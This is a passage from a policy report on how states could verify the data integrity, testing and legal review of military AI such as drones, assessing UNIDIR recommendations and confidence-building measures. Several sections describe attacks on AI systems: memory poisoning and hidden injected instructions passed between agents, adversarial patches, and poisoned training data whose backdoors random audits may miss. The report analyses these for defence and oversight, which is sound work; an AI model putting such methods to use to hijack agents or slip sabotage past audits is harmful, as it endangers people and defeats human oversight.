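| Confidentiality attacks | Too narrow. The 2023 report covers secrets about the model, but an agent can also leak its owner's files |
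| Poisoning and evasion | Partly. Memory poisoning falls between them |
| Incorrect data | For lies, but not for injected instructions |
| Automation bias | Only where a person still reviews the output |

The 2023 report's broad headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability have lasted best. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Singapore, applies them to agents as the report applied them to simpler models.

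The distinction between poisoning and evasion fits AI agents less well because it assumes that a system learns first and is used afterwards. A false note in an agent's memory differs from poisoned training data because it does not change the model's parameters, so retraining would not remove it. It also differs from an evasion attack, such as a sticker on a sign, because it outlasts the input that caused it. Staff can easily delete the note, but they first have to identify which of perhaps thousands of notes is false.

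The category "incorrect data" does not fit an instruction to mark a village as empty, for a different reason. A second source can settle whether a claim that the village is empty is true, but the instruction is neither true nor false, so fact-checking would not identify it as a fault.

The biggest gap in the older lists is the lack of a category for permissions. In a poster in UNIDIR's *AISE26 Posters Presentations* (2026), RAND Europe states that every military AI capability is also a new attack surface. This is true, but it doesn't establish how likely an attack is or how much it could achieve. How much an attack on an agent could achieve depends largely on which tools the agent may use and what it may do without asking. For example, a successful injection is much more dangerous in an agent that can reassign drones than in one that can only draft a summary.

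The other gap is interaction between agents. SIPRI warns that agents working together at scale may behave in ways that are hard to predict and control. UNIDIR's earlier studies raised the issue of feedback between weapons in a swarm, but those weapons mostly exchange positions and signals. Agents can exchange instructions in ordinary language, so an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may pass it on to others as a request from a trusted agent.

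## Recommendations a state can carry out and check at home

UNIDIR advises governments on how to handle data, test systems, buy them and review their legality. A defence ministry can follow such advice and still be unable to prove that it did. A simple test, which is not UNIDIR's own, separates advice that someone can check from general good intentions. It asks whether a recommendation names five things:

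- an actor, meaning the office or company that has to do the work;
- an object, such as a training set or one version of a model;
- a measure that separates success from failure;
- a record that the actor has to keep;
- an independent checker with access to the object and the record.

A checker is independent if it does not answer to the people who build or buy the system. Inside a state, this could be the national audit office, a parliamentary committee with security clearance, or a military test centre outside the procurement chain. A recommendation that includes all five elements is a verifiable practice. "Test the drone thoroughly" includes only an object. "The test centre will fly the drone 300 times in smoke, log every result and give the auditors the log" includes everything except a pass mark.

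A recommendation that a state can't carry out and check at home can still be good advice. UNIDIR writes for states with very different armed forces, and a threshold that suits a large air force may be useless to a country buying its first ten drones.

### How the advice sorts

Kostopoulos ended the 2019 primer with five questions for policymakers. They are not recommendations a state can carry out, but they cover much of what the test requires. One is which organizations could best advise on standards for military data. Another is what designers can do "to demonstrate that they have appropriately mitigated data-related risks" when secrecy and intellectual property protect the software. Kostopoulos also asked what "indicators" would help commanders judge the quality and integrity of data, and what governments should do to secure the whole data chain. The last question is how armies could be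 more open about their use of data and predictive analytics, and whether such openness is desirable.

Holland Michel's 2020 study, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, proposed five avenues for action. Developing standard metrics for predictability and understandability is the one that matters most here, because many of UNIDIR's later recommendations cannot be checked without a metric. A test centre will get the most use from the four data issues in Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns*, each of which can be turned into a trial. Testers can hide part of the scene, blur the picture, supply a false position, or fly in a season missing from the training data.

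The most detailed advice is in UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024), which the researcher Yasmin Afina drafted after discussions with states. It covers everything from data collection to the disposal of old systems, in wording specific enough to test. UNIDIR published the draft to collect comments, and the final version, Lopez Conte's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), followed in October. In early 2026, UNIDIR also launched a project for companies, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*.

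In the table, the recommendations come from the 2024 draft unless the first column names another source.

| Recommendation | Actor | Object | Measure | Record | Independent checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing data should "remain separate from training data" | The state | Both data sets | No overlap | Not named | Not named | Checkable now |
| A "national repository of approved training data sets" | The state | The repository | It exists, and systems use it | The repository itself | Not named | Checkable now |
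| "Local acceptance tests" for purchased systems | The buyer | The system on offer | The test took place, with a pass mark left to the state | Not named | Not named | Checkable now, except for the pass mark |
| "Transparency reports" on testing | The state | Its tests | Publication | The report | Not named | Checkable now |
| Training data with "diversity, veracity and representation" | The state | Training sets | Left to the state | Not named | Not named | Checkable once a metric exists |
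| Testing data that reflect "the operational environment" | The state | Test sets | Left to the state | Not named | Not named | Checkable once a metric exists |
| "Indicators" of data quality (Kostopoulos) | Not named | Data in decision-support tools | The question asks for one | Not named | Not named | Checkable once a metric exists |
| "Periodic legal reviews" | The state | AI systems | No interval, with benchmarks left to the state | An internal or public report | Not named | Checkable once the state sets an interval and benchmarks |
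| Tests that cover "the full range of operational contexts" | The state | AI systems | Impossible to meet | Unspecified documentation | Unspecified oversight | General |
| Better "information security at all points of the data chain" (Kostopoulos) | Governments | The data chain | None | None | None | General |
| "Voluntary principles and practical guidelines" (industry framework) | Companies | Still to be defined at the launch | None at the launch | None at the launch | None at the launch | General |

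None of these recommendations specifies an independent body with the access needed to check compliance. UNIDIR suggests an "independent oversight body" with powers of investigation for transfers of AI technology between suppliers and buyers. For the national strategy as a whole, it suggests a "formal" oversight body, without calling for independence, and "third-party reviews as appropriate", which leaves a government free to decide against outside review.

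Keeping test data separate from training data is one of the easiest recommendations, but comparing the two lists of files is not enough to check it. A ten-minute flight filmed at 30 frames a second produces 18,000 pictures, and neighbouring ones are almost identical. If engineers divide them at random, no file appears in both sets, but the model is still tested on pictures almost identical to those it was trained on. An auditor should check that no flight contributes to both sets.

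The national repository UNIDIR proposes would make data easier to trace, but a thief or saboteur who got into it could reach the data behind many systems at once. An error in a shared training set would also spread to every model trained on it. UNIDIR does not mention these drawbacks in its proposal.

Some of the missing metrics would be fairly easy to devise for a single system. For a reconnaissance drone, an army could measure representation by comparing the conditions in the training set with those it expects the drone to meet. If 30% of the drone's flights will be over snow but only 2% of the training images show any, snow is underrepresented. Veracity could be the share of labels that two people also choose without seeing the original. Counting separate flights, places and vehicles would measure diversity better than counting images. Deciding what values are good enough is harder and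 takes experiments on the particular model.

UNIDIR's demand for testing in "the full range of operational contexts" can't be met. Five kinds of weather, four seasons, six kinds of terrain, five altitudes and four times of day already make 2,400 combinations. At 300 trials each, the army would need 720,000 trials, which would take almost a century at 20 a day. Simulation is much faster, but its results are only as reliable as the simulator. A ministry therefore has to choose the conditions that matter most and forbid use in the others.

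### What a run of successful trials proves

Suppose that a drone has the same probability p of failing on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That means below about 1% after 300 trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. Showing that a dangerous error happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without one. The true rate may be far lower than the trials can show.

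A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. If a drone fails once in 300 trials, the result supports only a failure rate below 1.6%. Supporting a rate below 1% would take about 475 trials with no more than one failure.

The formula is easy to misuse. Three hundred frames covering ten seconds of one flight are closer to one trial than to 300. Selective reporting is just as damaging. A drone with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its supplier runs the series 20 times and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting a series with no failures rises to 1 − (1 − 0.049)^20, or about 63%. Auditors therefore need a record of every trial, including those the supplier stopped early.

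The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose a drone completes 3,000 trials without a failure, but only 150 of them are in smoke. The bound for smoke alone is 3/150, or 2%. On a battlefield where half the flights are in smoke, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the army might quote.

### Two recommendations rewritten

UNIDIR wants states to be able to trace the "source of training and testing data", and to consider making this part of procurement. A state could do this by keeping a record of where each training set came from. It could meet the demand for realistic testing by running a test with stated conditions. Those conditions could draw on *Pathways to Action* (2026), a document from the government-led summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which calls for linking each system to "defined use cases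 for which they have been tested and validated".

The numbers and offices in these versions are illustrations:

| Part | Data provenance record | Test with stated conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The supplier, before the ministry accepts the system | The national test centre |
| Object | Every training set, including those behind any public model the supplier adapted | One version of the drone's software, for finding trucks by day over farmland from 50 to 150 metres up |
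| Measure | From 300 files drawn at random, auditors can trace every one to its origin and find no more than nine wrong labels | In clear air, smoke and snow, 300 independent passes each over civilian vehicles, with none labelled a military truck |
| Record | The origin, date, place, labeller, later changes and digital fingerprint of each file, with "unknown" where the supplier does not know | Every pass, including abandoned ones, with the conditions, pictures and scores |
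| Independent checker | The national audit office, which may open the files and visit the supplier | The same auditors, who may attend flights and run the pictures through the model again |

If the auditors can trace all 300 sampled files, probably fewer than 1% of the files in the full set are untraceable. If nine of the 300 labels are wrong, the sample's error rate is 3%, but the rate in the full set could be about 5%. A ministry that needs to confirm a lower rate than that has to pay for a larger sample.

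This audit is good at finding careless errors but much less likely to find sabotage. If an enemy has poisoned 250 of 100,000 images, a random sample of 300 has only a 53% chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance would require sampling about 1,200. Auditors could also examine a poisoned image and miss the trigger, especially if the label is correct. Still, once investigators had found a poisoned image, the record would help them trace related files.

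The flight test has a different weakness. A good drone with a true error rate of 0.1% in every condition has only a 41% chance of completing all 900 passes without an error, so the ministry would reject it more often than not. Running more trials would be better than setting a stricter pass mark. With 475 passes in each condition and one error allowed, the test would still support an error rate below 1%, and the drone would have a 92% chance of passing in any one condition.

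If a drone passes its tests in clear air and smoke but fails in snow, the ministry can still buy it, approve it for the conditions it passed, and ban its use in snow. Commanders then know the limit, and an auditor can compare flight logs with weather records to check whether they respected it.

The test also doesn't count the trucks a drone misses. A drone that labelled nothing would pass every time, so the army needs a second measure, the number of real trucks the drone finds.

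### Opponents and red teams

The 3/n bound assumes random trials, so it does not hold against an enemy who looks for failures and repeats them. If a painted pattern always makes the drone mistake a bus for a truck, the drone can complete 3,000 trials without meeting the pattern and still fail on every bus the enemy paints with it. More random trials would not help, since the pattern might never turn up by chance.

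Armies can instead hire a red team, a group that plays the enemy and looks for failures. UNIDIR recommends "adversarial stress-testing for edge cases" but does not suggest how much effort to put into it. A red team may find nothing because it had too few people or too little time. The red team's report should therefore state the number of people, their skills, the time and money they had, and whether they could see the model and its training data. It should also describe the attacks they tried outdoors. RAND's patches worked far better in digital tests than outdoors, so a red team that works only on a computer can miss much of what matters and raise false alarms.

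A red team that finds a way to fool the drone has firm evidence of a weakness. The time it took gives a rough idea of how much effort an enemy would need for the same attack. Repeating the exercise with the same effort after a repair can show whether the attack has become harder.

Failure to find a weakness proves much less. The 3/n reasoning can be applied to teams, and the result is sobering. If ten independent teams each spend 20 days attacking the drone and none succeeds, the exact version of the formula gives

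1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

An eleventh team of the same kind could still have up to a 26% chance of success. That figure applies only to similar teams, not to an enemy with a captured drone and two years to study it.

A state can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain unfound by having two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with four in common. The second team found four of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way. The estimate is probably too low here, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the subtle ones. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to delay a purchase, but a low one is only weak evidence that few weaknesses remain.

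### How specific official practice already is

Some armed forces have much more detailed guidance than UNIDIR offers. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) runs to more than 190 pages. It describes 13 challenges, such as data, black-box components and exploitable weaknesses, and includes a matrix that matches them to 29 methods. The methods include adversarial testing, post-acceptance testing and an automated search for outliers and boundaries. A boundary search would suit a detector that works in light fog but suddenly fails when the fog gets a little thicker. Another method, task-based certification, is close to REAIM's idea of approving a system only for defined uses.

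The Department of Defense also acknowledges in the guidebook that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". If the office that writes the requirements leaves them untestable, a test centre cannot later check whether the system meets them. The department adds that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. This shift supports introducing records and checks early in a system's life, where most of UNIDIR's data recommendations also apply.

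The guidebook's main readers are independent government test teams, so the United States already has people who could fill the checker's role. But the guidebook is "not a directive" and expressly leaves out organizational roles and responsibilities, so a programme manager can skip a method without breaking any rule in it. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that do not physically act, such as software that ranks targets for a commander, so those need their own tests.

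Britain puts more weight on obligation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires the ministry's AI to follow national and international law and to align with five principles, including reliability and the mitigation of bias and harm, and it gives guidance on assurance. However, how well anyone can check that a system is reliable depends on how the project measures reliability. Ideally, a state would combine obligations like Britain's with methods as detailed as the American ones.

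Both documents are public, so a smaller state can borrow methods from them instead of developing its own from scratch. However, publishing the methods does not give outsiders the results, so a reader can learn how a US test team should attack a drone's vision system but not whether any team did so or what happened.

### Legal review as a procedure

Legal review is the only recommendation here that a treaty already requires. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the protocol's parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article specifies who must carry out the review and what they must review, but the test of lawfulness leaves much to judgement. The article also prescribes no form of record and no outside checker, so a binding rule like this can be harder to check than a voluntary one.

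UNIDIR wants states to conduct reviews while they are buying, testing, evaluating and adopting a system, with "clear guidelines and benchmarks to measure compliance", and to repeat them periodically. It also wants tools that flag changes in a system's parameters and performance. A ministry could combine these ideas in a procedure like this:

1. The programme office describes the intended use, the places and times of use, and the targets.
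2. The test centre gives the lawyers its results for each condition, together with the red team's report.
3. The lawyers decide whether the weapon is lawful and write any limits on its use into the approval.
4. The approval lists the events that require a new review, such as a new model, a new sensor, a new region or a rise in field errors.
5. Auditors check that every weapon in service has an approval that matches its software and its use.

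The second step matters because lawyers can only judge what they receive. A lawyer who sees only a high overall score has no reason to ask about smoke. In the last step, the auditors can find a missing or outdated approval by comparing two lists, without having to read the legal reasoning.

The procedure can't guarantee a sound judgement, even when the file is complete. Ministry lawyers may feel pressure to approve a weapon that has already cost billions. An early review helps, because changing a design is cheaper before production starts.

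Lawyers can disagree about whether REAIM's call for reviews of AI-enabled "weapons, means, and methods of warfare" covers a planning tool or an agent that updates a map. A ministry does not have to wait for them to agree before deciding to review any software whose output regularly leads to strikes.

### Testing again after an update

Test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. If engineers retrain the model to recognise trucks in snow, they change the same internal numbers that it uses in the desert, so its desert performance may get worse even if the earlier version had a record of 3,000 clean trials.

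Repeating the full test after every update quickly becomes impractical. With weekly updates and 3,000 trials each, the army would need 156,000 trials a year. It could update less often, but then the drone would fall behind an enemy that changes its decoys every few days. According to *Known Unknowns*, mismatched data cause failures, so armies have a reason to retrain often, but the amount of testing required discourages them from doing so.

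As a reasonable compromise, engineers can run every new version on a large stored set of pictures within hours and compare its results with the old version's under each condition. The test centre then flies a smaller number of new trials, concentrating on the conditions the update was meant to improve and those where it did worse on the stored pictures. Until the full series of trials is complete, the new version gets a narrower approval. For example, the army might let it find trucks for an analyst but not pass targets directly to a weapon.

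The stored pictures become less useful for testing as they are reused, because developers who see the results after each update can gradually fit the model to that particular test. UNIDIR warns that developers with access to test data may optimise for it at the expense of performance in real use. To limit this, the test centre can keep part of the set secret and replace it regularly. It should also record how often each developer has received a score.

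One cheap check on updates requires almost no judgement. The test centre stores a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, and an inspector computes the fingerprint of the model in a drone at the base. If they differ, the army is flying a model that the centre did not test. The comparison takes minutes and reveals nothing about how the model works. The check does not work for a system that keeps learning in the field, because its fingerprint changes as it learns. For such a system, the army would have to freeze the model at intervals and test each frozen version, or limit what the model may learn.

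### Secrecy and commercial ownership

Kostopoulos identified secrecy and intellectual property as obstacles to showing that designers had dealt with data risks. At home, secrecy is the smaller of the two. A state can give its auditors security clearance, and they can report to parliament, for example, that 11 of 12 systems had complete records, without naming the twelfth or describing its fault. An enemy would learn little from that, but could exploit a published figure for how often a system fails in smoke.

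Secrecy makes it easier to avoid scrutiny, because outsiders cannot tell whether a ministry classified a test report to keep it from an enemy or to spare the minister embarrassment. UNIDIR leaves states to decide whether reports on legal compliance should be public or internal. An internal report is enough for an audit if the auditors have a legal right to see it and the ministry cannot choose which reports to hand over.

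Small states may not have auditors who understand machine learning. They could share a test centre with allies, and UNIDIR recommends bilateral agreements for exchanging good practice. The partners would have to trust one another with knowledge of their weapons' weaknesses, so this will suit close allies better than neighbours on good terms.

Commercial ownership is harder to overcome because the supplier may have the only copy of the training data. The supplier may see the data as its main advantage over competitors, or may lack the right to share them. UNIDIR asks states to define ownership and licensing rights in public–private partnerships. It sees intellectual property partly as a way to protect sensitive technology, but the same rights can prevent the buyer's auditors from examining the data.

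A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. It can require the supplier to let auditors inspect the data on site without taking copies, or to have a third party hold a copy for use after an accident. It can also require the supplier to keep the data for as long as the weapon is in service. A large ministry paying for a new system can realistically get these conditions, but a small country buying 20 finished drones may have to accept the standard contract.

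An acceptance test is then the best option because it needs only the drone. UNIDIR's recommendation to test foreign and off-the-shelf systems locally is therefore one of its most practical. The buyer can fly the drone over its own roads and vehicles, in its own weather, without knowing what data the model was trained on. The test can show that the drone performs badly in local snow, but it is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Finding one usually requires access to the training data or the model.

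Even the developers of large commercial language models often don't know exactly what is in the training text, so a rule that rejected every incomplete provenance record would exclude nearly all of these models. Accepting "unknown" as an answer is more honest, provided that it limits how the model can be used. For instance, a ministry could let such a model summarise documents but not edit a map that gunners use.

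### Companies and the rules they are to follow

Much of the evidence an auditor would need comes from companies. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for UNIDIR, argues that companies settle much of the design of military AI long before anyone deploys it. States therefore have good reason to want rules for suppliers.

UNIDIR launched its industry framework with the UN human rights office at the 2026 REAIM summit. In its account of the summit, UNIDIR (2026) wrote that the framework "sets out" voluntary guidelines. But according to the project's own page at the time, the framework "will be" a set of principles and guidelines that governments, companies, academics and civil society would write together. At its launch, the framework was still a plan and had no provisions for companies to follow.

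The page lists Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors, and notes that others chose not to be listed. Microsoft also helps to fund the UNIDIR programme that produced both the draft guidelines and *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (2025), UNIDIR's policy road map. Microsoft sells technology to armed forces, so it is helping to pay for research on how states should govern its own products and to write the standards for its own industry.

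There is no public evidence that Microsoft has changed a UNIDIR recommendation, and several governments fund the same programme. Companies know things that diplomats do not, such as which records engineers already keep and which tests would take a year. Rules written without their input could easily be unworkable. UNIDIR states that taking part implies no endorsement and no binding commitment, so a company gains no formal certificate of good behaviour.

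Omission is a greater worry than bribery or pressure. A company has little reason to oppose a principle such as "use high-quality data", but good reason to oppose an auditor's right to open its files. Over many rounds of drafting, the details that would burden companies may disappear, leaving only the principles. The lack of binding commitments makes this worse in one respect, because a contributor can influence the text and then ignore it.

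The anonymity of some contributors is the hardest part to defend, because readers cannot judge whose interests shaped a text without knowing who worked on it. Some contributors may have legitimate reasons to stay anonymous, such as a secret contract. UNIDIR could publish the drafts and the changes each type of contributor requested, even if some names stay hidden. Readers could then see, for example, whether suppliers had asked to replace "independent audit" with "internal assessment".

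Governments can also use procurement to limit the influence of companies. A ministry can make a voluntary guideline binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, and can add the audit rights that the guideline lacks. This would work best if several large buyers used the same clause, since a supplier would then find it harder to refuse one of them and sell to the others.

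## Recommendations that other states would have to check

A national auditor with security clearance can open files, attend test flights and compare a drone's software with the version the test centre approved. A foreign government can do none of this without the permission of the drone's owner, who may have good reasons to refuse. Any proposal for action between states also has to name an actor, an object, a measure, a record and an independent checker, even though the checker may be a state that later becomes the owner's enemy.

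### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

*Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), which deals with decision-support software, is UNIDIR's fullest discussion of this problem. For missiles and raw materials, inspectors can control access, monitor transfers and count inventory. If a treaty allows 100 missiles and inspectors find 104, a party has violated it. Counting works because a missile takes a long time to build, is hard to hide and does not change overnight.

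Engineers can copy a trained model in minutes, so a state that deletes one in front of inspectors may have kept a copy. They can replace a drone's model just as quickly, so an inspector who takes the model's digital fingerprint cannot know which model the drone will use later that day. Inspectors also cannot tell a model's purpose from its file, since the same detector can count trucks for an analyst or pick targets for a weapon.

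Persi Paoli and colleagues favour risk assessment and statistically meaningful spot checks over strict accounting for intangible technology. Suppose an army secretly loads an undeclared model onto 50 of its 1,000 drones. Inspectors who check 60 drones at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. But if the army hears of the visit a day ahead, it can replace the model on all 50, and the chance falls to zero. Even inspectors with full access would have no agreed standard to apply, because states haven't settled how predictable or explainable a military system must be.

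The study's main precedent comes from biological weapons. In the early 1990s, a group of government experts known as VEREX examined 21 possible verification measures over four sessions and found that some might work better in combination. Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that verification is possible when it rests on a well-established, legally binding treaty, which military AI does not have. A treaty may be necessary for inspections, but this precedent shows that it does not guarantee them. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its members since 1975 and still has no inspection system, in large part because the United States rejected a draft of one in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit factories, is a better example of verification based on a treaty.

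Openness about testing can also help an opponent, who could exploit a published failure rate. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that states publish their guidelines for testing and data management and their procedures for legal review, but not necessarily the results. This is a sensible compromise, although procedures can also reveal useful information. If the published list of test conditions includes smoke, dust and snow but not heavy rain, an enemy may move its trucks in heavy rain.

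In principle, two states could test a model without revealing it. They would agree on a set of pictures and jointly build a sealed computer that runs the owner's model on them and displays only "pass" or "fail". Nuclear experts have designed similar devices for checking warheads. The owner could still submit a better model than the one its drones carry, so inspectors would also have to compare the tested model's digital fingerprint with those of the models on drones in the field. A series of small tests, each on one kind of weather, would also reveal where the model fails. The method might suit two states that already trust each other a little, but it is too demanding as a first step.

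### What UNIDIR proposes

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as sharing information, that states take to reduce mistrust and miscalculation. Puscas compiled the 2023 catalogue of AI risks to prepare for such measures, but expressly offered no options for them "at this stage", so the report contains none that a state could adopt or anyone could check. A second phase of the project was to explore possible measures with governments and others.

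The actual menu is in UNIDIR's 2025 road map, which has ten steps. The first is for UN member states to set up a regular forum on military AI. It could agree on principles, turn them into voluntary norms later, develop confidence-building measures, involve companies and academics, and train states that lack expertise. Under steps two and three, regional bodies such as the African Union would discuss the subject and compare notes with other regions. The remaining seven are for governments and armed forces at home:

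- step 4: a national strategy;
- step 5: governance bodies and review processes;
- step 6: transparency and accountability;
- step 7: data governance;
- step 8: management of a system throughout its life;
- step 9: training;
- step 10: a review of doctrine and rules of engagement.

For every step, UNIDIR states who should act, what they should do and why, but not how anyone else could check whether they did. The table covers the proposals that concern data integrity, testing or manipulation. "Confirmable" means that another state could check the main claim without the owner's help. "Trust" means that it would have to take the owner's word. "Aspiration" means that the proposal has no measure yet.

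| Proposal (step) | What another state could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary exchange of information (1) | That a document arrived, and whether it fits other evidence | Delivery confirmable, contents mostly trust |
| Notice of certain AI-enabled exercises or deployments (1) | Movements of troops and aircraft, but not their software | Partly confirmable |
| Joint expert groups on safety (1) | That the experts met | Meetings confirmable, frankness trust |
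| Reports of incidents and near misses (1) | Incidents that outsiders witnessed | Partly confirmable, near misses trust |
| Principles and voluntary norms, perhaps with testing protocols (1) | Nothing until states agree on a text with measures | Aspiration |
| Confidence-building measures for each region (2) | Nothing until a region adopts some | Aspiration |
| A strategy that covers data and testing (4) | That the state published it | Publication confirmable, practice trust |
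| Legal review during development and before deployment (5) | A procedure, if the state publishes one | Trust |
| Detailed logs of decisions on AI systems (6) | Nothing without access | Trust |
| Public findings after accidents "when possible" (6) | Only the findings that the state publishes | Publication confirmable, omissions trust |
| Data verification, security and provenance (7) | Nothing without access | Trust |
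| Testing and monitoring throughout a system's life (8) | Written policy, if public | Trust |
| Training against adversarial action (9) | Exercises that foreigners attend | Partly confirmable |

Outsiders can confirm little more than that a document exists or that a meeting took place. The recommended steps on data and testing would do the most to prevent failures, but outsiders would have to rely almost entirely on a state's word that it had taken them.

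Giving notice of exercises is the proposal closest to existing practice. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, which had 135 members when Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote, states announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets beforehand. Radars and satellites can detect a launch, so other states can tell when one wasn't announced. But a drone that chooses its own targets looks like one with a remote pilot. A notice about military AI would therefore work better if it covered something other states can see, such as where and when armed drones able to select targets will fly. Neighbours could then at least report any drone they saw outside the announced zone.

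### A worked example: test descriptions and incident notices

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, both fly armed drones near their common border. Each sends the other a yearly description of how it tests its drones. Each also promises to report any serious incident within 24 hours. An incident is serious if a drone crosses the border, attacks without an order or hurts someone by mistake.

| | Test descriptions | Incident notices |
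|---|---|---|
| Shared | Who runs the tests, how many trials each version gets, whether a red team takes part and what triggers a new test | Time, place, type of drone, whether the flight is over and whether anyone ordered it |
| Hidden | Results, training data, the model and the exact conditions | The technical cause and the input that triggered it |
| How the other side could catch a false report | Satellite pictures of the test range, public budgets and audit reports | Radar tracks, wreckage, satellite pictures and witnesses |
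| What the sender gains | The same information from its neighbour | Less risk that the neighbour mistakes a fault for an attack |
| What the receiver gains | Some idea of how careful its neighbour is, and perhaps a test worth copying | A reason to telephone before it shoots |

Some false test descriptions would be easy to doubt. If state A claims 3,000 test flights for each version of its software and releases a new version every month, it must fly 36,000 tests a year, or nearly 100 a day. Satellite pictures of an almost empty test range would give state B a reason to doubt this. However, state A could answer that it ran most of the trials in simulation, which satellites cannot observe.

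Suppose B has a 40% chance of learning about any one of A's serious incidents without being told. If A conceals one incident, B will probably not find out. If A conceals five and the chances are independent, B has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6^5) of discovering at least one. The real figure would be lower, because A would choose to hide the incidents with the fewest witnesses. The arrangement therefore deters routine concealment better than it deters a single lie, and it can do almost nothing about near misses inside A's own territory.

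A could also send a false notice that describes a deliberate spy flight as a navigation fault. Suppose A reports three such faults in two months, and all three drones passed near the same radar station. If only a tenth of the border lies near the station, the chance that three drones straying at random would all pass near it is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. A nearby jammer, or a valley that confuses the drones' navigation, could also explain the pattern, so B would have reason to question A but no proof that it lied.

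A can make its records more credible without showing them to B. With each annual description, it could give B a digital fingerprint of the complete test file. After a disputed accident, A could show the file to a neutral expert, who would recompute the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had rewritten the file since the accident, but not that A had tested honestly. A could still refuse to show the file.

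The notice should leave out the cause. If B's jamming brought down A's drone, A would reveal that the jammer works by giving a full account. If notices had to include the cause, A would therefore stop reporting the incidents most likely to start a fight. The time, the place and a statement that nobody ordered the flight are enough to give B a reason to wait.

The benefits are unequal because a state with good satellites and radar can detect more false notices and needs the notices less, while a poorer neighbour depends on them and can check few. A regional organization could reduce this gap by collecting both sides' notices and paying for commercial satellite images. Persi Paoli and colleagues use the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's list of features of successful confidence-building measures, which includes reciprocity, small first steps and verification. By these criteria,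 A and B should start with the incident notices, because incidents, unlike tests, often have outside witnesses.

### Would a norm against tampering work?

In 2015, government experts at the UN developed 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and all UN members later reaffirmed them, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*. The UNIDIR paper *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, September 2026) looks for lessons in these norms for future talks on military AI, including on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

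Several of the 11 have natural counterparts in military AI. These versions are illustrations:

| Cyber norm | Possible AI version | Could another state check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the integrity of supply chains | Keep public training data and models free of planted errors | Partly, because anyone can examine public data |
| Report software vulnerabilities responsibly | Warn other users about a flaw in a shared model | It could see a warning, but not a state's silence |
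| Do not harm other states' computer emergency teams | Do not attack teams that investigate AI accidents | Only if the victim reveals the attack and can trace it |

A more ambitious norm would forbid states to tamper with one another's training data or safety functions, such as a drone's stop command or the software that keeps it inside a zone. One good reason to want this is that someone who poisons an enemy's model often cannot know whom the weapon will hit. Another is that armies and civilians use many of the same public datasets, so poisoned data meant for one army can reach hospitals, neutral countries and even the state that planted it. And a drone that no longer responds to its stop command endangers everyone nearby, whichever side owns it.

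Armed forces have good reasons to refuse. The law generally permits them to deceive an enemy, and making its drones miss can save soldiers and civilians. They would give up a useful weapon in exchange for a promise they cannot check. A state that is attacked may never find the backdoor, or may keep the discovery secret. If it does go public, it has to persuade other states that it has identified the right culprit, probably without revealing its intelligence sources.

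A narrower promise would have a better chance. States could agree not to tamper with public datasets, and not to alter another state's stored software or data in ways that disable a stop command or make a weapon more likely to hit civilians. Decoys, camouflage and jamming would remain acceptable. An army could still cause much of the same danger without breaking its promise, because jamming can also block a stop command and a false navigation signal can lead a drone out of its permitted zone.

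The promise would matter most in peacetime, when a state cannot justify sabotage as a way to stop an attack. But intruders also have the most time to plant a backdoor in peacetime, so the states best able to plant one would have the least reason to sign.

In *A UN Effect*, a study of how the European Union applies the cyber norms, Pawlak (2026) writes that agreement alone does not improve security and that the effect depends on what governments do to carry the norms out. A government could, for example, publish an order forbidding its own cyber forces to tamper. Other states could confirm that the order exists, but they would have to trust that the forces obey it. The order would still give military lawyers grounds to object to an operation and give a victim a public commitment to cite.

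### What states have taken up

The UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, their mandate was to let states share views, with a factual summary to follow for the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but reached no consensus. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States did not attend.

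Most states wanted a new UN process, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, and several wanted it to focus on specific topics such as confidence-building measures. China supported a new process, and Russia was willing to talk if decisions required consensus, which would let any one state block them. An incident-notification scheme without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the armed forces whose accidents other states would most want to hear about.

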